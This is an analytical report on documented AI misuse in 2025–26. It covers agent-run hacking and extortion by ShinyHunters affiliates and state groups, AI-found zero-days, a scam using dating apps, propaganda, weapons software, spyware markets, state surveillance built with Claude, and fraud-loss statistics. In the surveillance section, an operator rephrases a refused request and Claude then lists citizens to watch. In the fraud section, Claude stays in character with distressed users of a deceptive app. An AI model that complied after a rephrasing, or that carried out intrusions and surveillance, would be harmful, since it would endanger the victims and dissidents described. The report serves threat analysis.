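The second case involves ShinyHunters, a loose criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude, and one of them specialised in targeting companies that store other companies' data.

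This affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's client organisations. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let someone into an account without a password, from over 40 corporate customers. Anthropic says the token theft took about 34 hours and that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

The number of organisations affected is a poor measure of what AI added to an attack. One break-in reached 200 organisations because they all kept data with the same provider, so a human attacker would have reached them too. Once someone had found the tokens, copying them probably didn't need much intelligence. AI contributed more by finding its way around an unfamiliar system. Anthropic describes operators who gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen password, and often didn't understand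 the victim's systems themselves. Claude explored the systems, wrote the programs it needed and kept trying until it was finished.

Other break-ins by the affiliates were just as quick. In one, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. This leaves a security team little time to notice, especially at night.

When the affiliates found keys to a victim's Claude account, they also ran their own attacks through it, in one case for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing power, and the activity appeared under the name of a legitimate customer. That makes misuse harder to spot, because investigators have less reason to suspect a reputable company's account.

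### From adviser to operator

According to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*, hackers used to ask an AI model to write malware, explain a flaw or draft a deceptive email, and then carry out the attack themselves. In most of the cyber operations in the September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

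The shift was already under way in 2025. That August, an Anthropic report described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, which is the older pattern. It also described an attacker who had Claude Code break into systems and steal data for extortion. According to a summary by Particle News, this attack hit at least 17 organisations, and Claude analysed their stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, from about $75,000 to more than $500,000.

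Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The Verge Today quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that people were involved only at a few critical points, to tell Claude to continue, stop or check something again.

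| Operation | Published | Attacker | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | August 2025 | A criminal | At least 17 organisations |
| GTG-1002 | November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| GTG-50029 | September 2026 | One political hacker | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Software provider | September 2026 | ShinyHunters affiliate | One provider, about 200 clients |

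In 2026, a wider range of attackers worked this way. In the most striking case, GTG-50029, a single French-speaking person attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, running the campaign entirely on stolen AI keys. The attacker built a dark web site where anyone could search tens of millions of leaked records for people connected with the targeted political movement. The attacker broke into a third of the targets, probably a higher share than GTG-1002 managed. That is weak evidence of greater skill, though, since a small party's website is presumably easier to break into than a well-defended government network.

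Anthropic partly attributes the spread to free software. GTG-1002 built its own system for directing agents, but anyone can now download a public one that does much the same job. Anthropic overstates the case when it concludes that attackers of every kind have access to the same advanced capabilities, because a lone hacker with good software still lacks a state's informants, protection from arrest and patience.

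Other companies' reports describe typical misuse as more modest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, found attackers fitting AI into their existing methods, such as a scam network apparently based in Cambodia that wanted to be more efficient and make fewer mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in November because some malware had begun to use AI to change its behaviour while running. Yet in February 2026 the group was still mainly reporting productivity gains. The next edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, found that attackers mostly use AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

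Companies also mean different things by "autonomous". In a case from the second quarter of 2026, a criminal gave an AI coding tool a prompt and instructions, and within six hours it had planned, built and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys. Google nevertheless said in early September that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security. Two days later, Anthropic described attacks on several victims at once that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. Both accounts can be true if Google counted only attacks with no human involvement, because the people in Anthropic's cases still chose targets and decided how to make money from the results.

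More autonomous AI doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy mainly reduces the work each attack takes, so criminals can target victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

### Flaws that attackers found with AI

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web.

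The kind of flaw helps explain why AI might have found it. Conventional tools test whether unusual inputs crash a program, or search its code for known dangerous patterns. This program didn't crash and its code looked correct, but the developer had written in an exception based on misplaced trust. A language model can infer what the login code is supposed to do and detect that the exception defeats that purpose.

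Google inferred the use of AI from the attackers' script, which contained tutorial-like explanations, a neat textbook layout and an official-looking but made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model also discovered the flaw, though Google has high confidence in both. According to UDN's *Google GTIG 發布 AI 威脅追蹤報告 攻擊者利用AI提升攻擊速度和規模*, Google doesn't believe the attackers used its own Gemini model and ruled out Anthropic's Mythos.

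The exploit may never have harmed anyone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals made mistakes that probably hindered them, and Google warned the software's developer, who released a fix. The exploit matters because it shows that criminals can get this kind of help without access to the most capable models.

One of Anthropic's cases suggests that it wasn't a fluke. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates and probably based in Changsha, had AI agents search for flaws around the clock. One automated search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those were real, but the group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

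Google identified another milestone in mid-November. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* describes a system called exploit_agent that Google found on an exposed server. When a software company releases a security update, exploit_agent compares the old and new code to find the flaw, writes an attack and launches it against systems that may not have installed the update yet. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers fully automate finding and exploiting flaws.

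Fixes already existed for these flaws, so they weren't zero-days. But people and companies often take days or weeks to install updates, and an automated attacker can use that delay. The server also held stolen data and tools for controlling hacked websites. However, Google hasn't said how many victims there were or shown that the data was stolen using an attack written by exploit_agent.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* follows that claim with a recommendation of the company's own security products. In its full report, Google was more restrained. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months and noted that current attacks leave plenty of traces because attackers are giving up stealth for speed. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to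 mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale.

### Fraud, propaganda and weapons

The one fraud case in Anthropic's report shows how AI can replace labour. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that claimed to have only human members. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking. Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages. Writing that many in the same time would take about 350 people if each wrote one message a minute for eight hours a day.

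The studio still mixed paid human workers into the apps, roughly one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and convince users that the service was genuine. The case also exposed a weakness in Claude's safeguards. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the scheme. In a few conversations, users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, and the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

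OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has a larger share of everyday crime, including romance scams and a fake legal service, alongside covert propaganda. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) adds a state-linked harassment campaign. The people behind these schemes used familiar tactics and combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Some used different AI models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains, so a single company may see only part of an operation.

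AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but getting people to read it is still hard. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Few real people reacted to the articles. Anthropic put the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence campaigns by how far they spread. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category because it had a radio station. Google also found that AI had not given propagandists breakthrough capabilities.

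In the weapons cases, engineers used Claude in place of programmers. Anthropic describes three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group developed guidance software for rockets and missiles, using one copy of Claude to write code and another to review it. Its test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. A Russian freelance team wrote software for attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards, and Anthropic reports no use in combat. These groups already had engineering skills and hardware, so the cases aren't evidence that AI could help someone with neither to build a guided missile.

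The biological cases are the hardest to interpret. They involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Research on a dangerous virus can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the early stages may look the same. In one case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. Anthropic presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its restrictions, and says explicitly that they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

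The remaining area, surveillance, includes Anthropic's cases of spyware vendors and of governments that monitor their critics.

### Why the strongest models are almost absent

The attackers in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, apart from one distillation case.

Safeguards and access are both part of the explanation. The bird flu researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the better ones blocked the work. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because it considered their safeguards weaker. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

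A less reassuring explanation is that Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, so attackers couldn't use it for the whole period the report covers. Stronger models may also attract more careful users, whose misuse is harder to find.

The models that attackers used were capable. Opus 5, for example, drafted an entire grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The cases show what people can already do with widely available models, but they're poor evidence of what the same people could do with the best ones.

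### Frequency, harm and the missing comparison

Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these reports, because they give neither the total number of harmful operations nor the number of comparable legitimate ones. The closest thing to a count comes from Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, which found about 35 separate biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search for fraud or hacking would be more useful than another dozen reports of unusual cases. A rise in the number of published cases could mean that misuse had grown, that detection had improved, or that the company had decided to publish more.

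The harm in these cases can't be added up into a total. One ended with hundreds of thousands of stolen identity records, another with a failed rocket test, and the zero-day may have had no victims. Anthropic doesn't say how much the dating apps' users lost. Estimates of financial losses come from other sources, such as police complaints, which also have limitations.

It is even harder to say what would have happened without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the hacking cases it reported depended on a technique new to defenders. The ShinyHunters collective was already stealing data on a large scale, and Russian intelligence would have spied on Ukraine without AI. For attackers like these, AI's benefit is more victims or faster results. The benefit could be greater for the lone political hacker, who did work that would once have required a team. But without AI, that hacker might have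 run a smaller campaign, recruited a few people or done nothing.

Case reports probably also overrepresent careless attackers, because people who make fewer mistakes are less likely to be detected. Google found exploit_agent because someone had left a server exposed, and several of the criminals Anthropic described left identifying details in their own systems.

The largest gap in these records is the misuse of open-weight models. ynet's *גוגל* reports that a Chinese espionage group broke into organisations' cloud systems and ran open-source models there, using the victims' computing power and avoiding the checks on commercial AI services. Exploit_agent also used locally hosted models alongside commercial ones, and a Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. If better filters push more attackers towards open-weight models,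 the companies' reports could show less misuse while the real amount stays the same or grows.

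## Spyware vendors and surveillance builders

A government that wants to read a critic's phone needs either hackers who can break into it or a company that sells the tools to do it. Many states buy these tools, partly because they lack their own specialists, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a think-tank study of the trade's middlemen. AI may make such tools much cheaper. But the documented uses of AI in surveillance so far are mostly writing software and sorting people into categories, and there is little public evidence that vendors use it to break into phones.

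### The spyware business

The best-known products are Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa. Predator shows its operator everything that happens on a phone and can switch on the microphone and camera, according to The Record. Some attacks work only if the victim taps a link, while "zero-click" attacks require no action from the victim.

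Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in April 2026 that around 100 countries had bought commercial hacking tools, up from 80 in 2023 (SOFX, *NCSC CEO Warns "Cybersecurity Naivety" Must End*, 2026). These tools include more than spyware, and a country that buys them doesn't necessarily abuse them.

The sellers are harder to count. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* reports that the Atlantic Council counted 561 entities in 46 countries, including investors, suppliers and individuals as well as vendors. The United States had 31 of the investors, Israel 26 and Italy 12. The Atlantic Council also found that vendors often hide behind holding companies and partners. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes how brokers and resellers arrange sales that export controls would otherwise have prevented.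 Some vendors settle where the rules are loose. First Wap, which tracks phones without leaving a trace on them, operates from Jakarta for this reason, according to an investigation quoted in *First Wap* (Schneier, 2025).

NSO says it sells only to vetted governments, for use against serious crime and terrorism. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* notes that independent investigations have repeatedly contradicted this, finding that governments in Mexico and the Middle East used Pegasus against journalists, dissidents and human rights workers. Freedom House, which monitors political rights, has identified 48 governments that pursue their critics abroad, at least 19 of which use commercial spyware.

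### Why vendors need a steady supply of flaws

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and breaking into a modern phone often requires a chain of several. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes one such chain on Android phones. The chain combined one flaw each in the part of Chrome that displays web pages, the software that handles graphics, and the driver for the graphics chip.

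If the phone's maker fixes any flaw in a chain, the chain stops working on every updated phone. NSO reportedly kept several zero-day exploits ready and switched between them as fixes came out, according to the Atlantic Council. Only a handful of vendors can afford people skilled enough to find flaws in iPhones, which has helped limit the market.

A count of zero-days covers only part of the surveillance industry, because some companies track people without breaking into their phones. Webloc, a product analysed in Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), follows the movements of hundreds of millions of people using location data bought from apps and advertisers. Other companies exploit weaknesses in the networks that connect mobile operators, and Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* found that such tracking can go unnoticed for years.

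### Google's count for 2025

Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. It attributed 42 of the 90. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google linked 18 to spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, counting both definite and likely cases. Criminals seeking money accounted for the other nine. Vendors had never ranked above states until then. Vendors also led by 15 to 12 among firm attributions, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

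The count covers only flaws that attackers used before a fix was publicly available. Google finds and attributes them through its own investigations and public reports that it considers reliable, though it can't confirm all of those reports. The count omits flaws that nobody detected or disclosed.

The vendors' lead of three is small compared with the 48 flaws that Google couldn't attribute to anyone. Google may also be undercounting both groups, because vendors have become better at hiding their work and state groups favour routers and security appliances, most of which can't run the software that companies use to detect intrusions.

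Google also counts flaws rather than attacks or victims, which complicates the comparison. If every vendor needed three flaws to get into a phone and every state group needed one to get into a router, the vendors' 18 flaws would provide six ways in, while the states' 15 flaws would provide 15. The real difference is smaller because a single flaw is sometimes enough for an attack on a phone. In one set of attacks on Samsung phones, a malicious image file could expose all of a phone's photos and videos through one flaw.

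The ranking suggests that governments now buy a larger share of their exploits, not that companies spy more than governments do. Google's figure for vendors includes exploits used by their customers, and Clement Lecigne, a Google security engineer, told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks "primarily sell to nation-states".

### Predictions about AI and spyware

The Atlantic Council expects AI to lower the cost of finding flaws, which would let existing vendors expand and new ones enter the market. Buyers would also need fewer skilled operators. Sanctions might become less effective, because a vendor with lower costs can survive on less revenue. But the Council also says demand could fall if states used AI to build their own tools.

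Most of this is still prediction. The closest documented case is the zero-day that Google believes criminals found with AI, but that flaw wasn't in a phone, and the criminals weren't a spyware vendor. Google's review of 2025 mentions faster discovery of flaws with AI only in its forecast for 2026. The lack of public evidence about vendors is only weakly reassuring, because a vendor that had found a phone flaw with AI would have good reason to keep it secret.

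Phone makers can use the same technology to search their own code, and every flaw they fix first is one that vendors can't sell. They can also rewrite old code in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, which accounted for about 35% of the zero-days in Google's count. It isn't clear which side gains more. A vendor needs only one working exploit chain, while a phone maker has to find the flaws and then get its fixes onto people's phones.

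### Phone-hacking kits that changed hands

The Atlantic Council cites two kits for hacking iPhones, Coruna and DarkSword, as evidence that AI is already putting spyware within reach of more people. Both have spread widely, but the published accounts of them suggest that this happened through resale rather than because of AI.

The iOS exploit kit Coruna contained 23 exploits in five complete chains, according to Google's description in Daring Fireball's *Google's Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026). It worked on versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023, when even the best AI models could handle only very short tasks. Help Net Security's *Coruna* traces its path from a surveillance company's customer to state-linked spies and then to criminals who wanted money. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass attack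 on iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Nobody has established how Coruna changed hands. iVerify sees similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government, which suggest but don't prove where the kit came from. According to PC Gamer, iVerify concluded that promises to restrict spyware to fighting crime and terrorism mean little once it is sold.

DarkSword is a newer phone exploit that uses six flaws and works on iOS versions 18.4 to 18.7. Schneier (2026), in *DarkSword Malware*, quotes Google's finding that several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups have used it since at least November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Anthropic also found DarkSword among the tools of GTG-20006, the Russian-linked spies who had AI agents repair their malware. So a group can now combine a phone exploit that someone else developed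 with AI that handles other parts of the operation.

An exploit kit loses much of its value as phones receive updates. Coruna doesn't work on iOS versions released after December 2023, so the people most exposed to its later users are those whose phones are old or haven't been updated.

### Surveillance work done with Claude

The surveillance chapter of Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company stopped between January and July 2026. In one of them, a commercial vendor was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributes the operation to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or to someone working for it.

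The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, such as clerical, military or youth. Claude also wrote posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. A company brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files described how such accounts could join private chat groups, copy the member lists and eventually lure members into installing spyware. Anthropic closed the S2T account in June, while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the company had taken those later steps against real people.

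Most of the other cases involve state offices or their contractors. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files covered Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. Each file had a section for anything officials could use as leverage over the person. The monthly total doesn't measure how accurate or useful the files were.

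Another operator, working in Chinese, used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operation also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities could pressure the family. In this documented case, AI did work for which an intelligence service would otherwise have had to hire an Arabic speaker.

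In Iran, two units linked to domestic security used 16 Claude accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. The other unit built a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected people's social media identities. Both units fed data into the same state system, in which each person's file had a tab for "action".

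Claude's safeguards worked unevenly. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. In a Chinese case, it first refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the operator rephrased the request, Claude produced a list of ten private citizens to question, intercept or watch closely. Code is especially hard to filter because a program that collects social media profiles may look much the same whether it serves a marketing company or a secret police force.

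Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). The cases support this at the level of groups, because the targets are mostly communities these governments have long watched. But lower costs could extend surveillance within those communities from people like cardinals, who would have had files anyway, to ordinary members of a congregation, who might not have.

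### Lakana 360

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who has changed SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer when people are meeting in secret. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model.

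Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and Anthropic says the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement. The component that writes dossiers doesn't require a warrant by default, and the system keeps data indefinitely.

Anthropic closed the consultant's account but acknowledges that this didn't stop the platform. Claude had helped design and write the software, and the finished product runs on computers in Mali with locally installed language models. Officers' requests for dossiers don't go through Anthropic, so the company can't see or refuse them. Closing the account ended Claude's help with repairs and new features, which another coding model could provide.

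The developer of an AI model can intervene against software like Lakana 360 only while someone is still building it. An office that sends its daily material to Claude is easier to disrupt, because losing access stops its work until it finds a replacement. The delay may be short, though. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen people move to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way.

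The case of Lakana 360 partly confirms the prediction that AI will let states build tools they once had to buy. But Lakana 360 gets its data from mobile networks, which a government can access through law or pressure. It didn't need a supply of zero-days, so it doesn't show that one consultant could build another Pegasus.

The platform reaches 25 million SIM cards but probably fewer people, because many people own more than one. Anthropic doesn't say how many dossiers the intelligence service has requested. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented abductions and detentions of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, but Anthropic doesn't connect any particular arrest to Lakana 360.

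### Sanctions and court rulings

The US government put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021 (Commerce Department, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021) and added Intellexa in July 2023. Listed companies can't freely buy American technology, and the listing has badly hurt NSO's finances. In May 2025, officials told reporters that the Trump administration had no plans to remove NSO from the list or to cancel an order that effectively bars the government from buying Pegasus (Stars and Stripes, 2025). NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

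The US government has been softer on Intellexa. Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2026) reports that the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had accused of helping to spread Predator. Google found in late 2025 that Intellexa was still selling very capable spyware despite pressure on the company.

The most important court case began in 2019, when NSO's Pegasus spyware compromised about 1,400 WhatsApp accounts in 20 countries and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, sued NSO. A jury awarded the company $167 million in May 2025. In October Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million but permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. The ban could matter more than the money, since NSO had warned the court that a ban might "force NSO out of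 business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NSO has appealed.

In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the ban. It said fewer than ten people, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon, had received malicious links, one of which imitated the news channel France 24. Hamilton rejected the accusation in October because WhatsApp hadn't provided "clear and convincing evidence". WhatsApp had relied on a single investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO but didn't reveal exactly how (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

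WhatsApp feared that the details would teach vendors how to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. The ruling didn't find that NSO had obeyed the ban, but it leaves companies that detect spyware to choose between protecting their methods and proving their case, which makes even a strong court order hard to enforce.

### An international code without penalties

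France and the United Kingdom launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. It produced a code for states in April 2025, which the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes as voluntary and non-binding. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that 27 countries had signed by July 2026. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, weren't taking part. Organisers planned to complete a second code, for companies, in November.

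The code has no penalty for governments that ignore it. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher quoted by Panagiotopoulos, thinks many governments would refuse to accept a penalty because they consider these tools important to their security. She credits the process with starting new government debates. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, objects that the process helps normalize spyware by defining responsible use.

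The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian study found little evidence that any signatory of the code had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies or their infrastructure remained in seven signatory countries, including the United States, Germany and Italy. Their presence alone doesn't prove that these countries broke their promises, because the code aims to restrain the trade rather than ban it.

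### Harm that financial losses don't capture

The 2025 ruling against NSO shows that money is a poor measure of the harm spyware does. The $4 million in damages comes to less than $3,000 for each of the 1,400 accounts, and it compensates Meta, not the people whose phones NSO's software attacked. A journalist may lose a source who is now afraid to talk, and the source may lose far more. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2026) and ten other organisations raised the danger to reporters and human rights defenders in a brief to the appeals court, but that danger can't be counted in a table of fraud losses.

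Many victims also never learn that they are being watched, because good spyware gives no sign of its presence. Those who do find out may have nobody to tell. A fraud victim can report the crime to the police, but the police may be running the surveillance of the ten citizens on the Chinese "control" list.

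## Figures on how much harm AI misuse does

Fraud has the best figures of any kind of AI misuse because police and banks add up the losses every year. Victims of fraud, unlike most victims of spyware, usually find out what happened and know how much money they lost. The losses run to billions a year, and official counts link only a few per cent of them to AI. That share is hard to trust because victims rarely know what tools a criminal used, and nobody knows how much the criminal would have stolen without AI.

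### Complaints to the FBI

People and companies reported $20.877 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, up 26% on 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The report covers about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first edition in 25 years with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

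A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI. This definition can miss cases in which a criminal had a chatbot write every message, because the victim may not have noticed. It can also include cases in which the criminal used no AI, such as a scam offering a fake investment in an AI company.

The share of losses linked to AI varies widely between types of crime:

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
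|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

These differences probably reflect what victims can see more than where criminals use AI. Investment fraudsters often show videos of celebrities praising a scheme, and a victim may later realise that the video was fake. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. An email written by a chatbot looks like any other competent email, and only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this fraud mention AI. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved.

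Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI and none reported a loss, but that doesn't mean AI-assisted ransomware is harmless. Even the $32 million total for all ransomware greatly understates the damage, because it leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. It also omits the losses of victims who give the FBI no figure or who report to a local field office.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint is about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. Most of the AI-related losses come from investment fraud, where losses are high anyway, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss is about $145,000 if the victim mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. AI could explain this smaller gap, but it could also be that the victims who mentioned AI were wealthier, or that people who lost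 more described the crime in more detail.

The growth in losses isn't a measure of AI's contribution either. In WMAR's *"You're on a hit list": FBI warns scammers*, FBI agent Keith Custer said losses had doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion in three years. He blamed organised criminals who now use AI, but also said some of the increase might be due to more people reporting losses. Reported losses grew faster in percentage terms before criminals had good chatbots than they have since. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that period. The FBI only began recording references to AI in 2025, so its data can't yet show a trend.

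### British and European figures

The police count for England, Wales and Northern Ireland is much smaller. Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends* records 956 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor in the financial year 2025–26, up from 193 the year before. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

A fivefold increase within a year could mean that criminals used AI more, but news coverage of deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) may also have made victims more likely to suspect AI. Some of the reports rest only on victims' belief that a criminal had cloned their voice to get past a bank's telephone security.

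The contrast with the American figures shows how much depends on the method of counting. British victims lost roughly £880 million to investment fraud in 2025, based on the daily figure in Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*. Even if all £9.6 million of AI-related losses came from investment fraud, they would be about 1% of that total, compared with 7% in the United States. The two British figures cover slightly different periods, but that can't explain a sevenfold gap. Investment fraud is an international business that uses the same social media platforms in both countries, so criminals are unlikely to use AI seven times as much against Americans.

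UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, describes fraud as the country's most common crime. Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4% from 2024, in a record 4.06 million cases, up 11%. The average loss per case therefore fell by about 6%, to roughly £315. Each defrauded card or account counts as a case, so one victim can be counted more than once (UK Finance, 2026).

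Tennant, in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the growth largely to criminals' use of AI. The pattern of more cases and smaller losses would fit that explanation, since AI makes it worthwhile to pursue victims with less money, but it would also fit an increase in ordinary card fraud. Banks generally can't tell who or what wrote the messages that persuaded a customer to make a payment.

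Unlike police and bank data, surveys include victims who never reported a crime. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, by the Home Office and DSIT, the government department responsible for technology, questioned British businesses and charities between August and December 2025. Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords, affected 38% of businesses, according to the summary *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar': Cyber Security Breaches Survey shows work still to be done* reports that this was much the same as the year before, and that the share of businesses hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that the share of businesses that noticed any breach or attack had already dropped from 50% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

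AI hasn't caused a visible surge in the number of British businesses under attack. But businesses can report only the attacks they notice, and well-written phishing emails are harder to notice. The attacks may also be getting more costly, since the proportion of breached businesses that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes no comparable count of AI-related crime. Its 2026 report, *The evolving threat landscape*, relies mainly on qualitative information from major investigations. It describes fraudsters who use AI to write call-centre scripts, and voice chatbots that screen large numbers of potential victims before a human takes over. These accounts are good evidence of how criminals use AI, but not of how much they earn from it. *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*, from the security professionals' association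 ASIS International, puts EU losses from online fraud at $64.1 billion in 2025. That is three times the FBI's total, but it covers online fraud in general, not only fraud that uses AI.

All these totals count money, which is a poor measure of some of the worst crimes. In the FBI's data, 214 complaints refer to AI and involve a crime against a child, and their reported losses total $9,866. Europol describes a case that would barely show up in figures for financial loss, a subscription service for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse that led investigators to 273 suspects in 2025.

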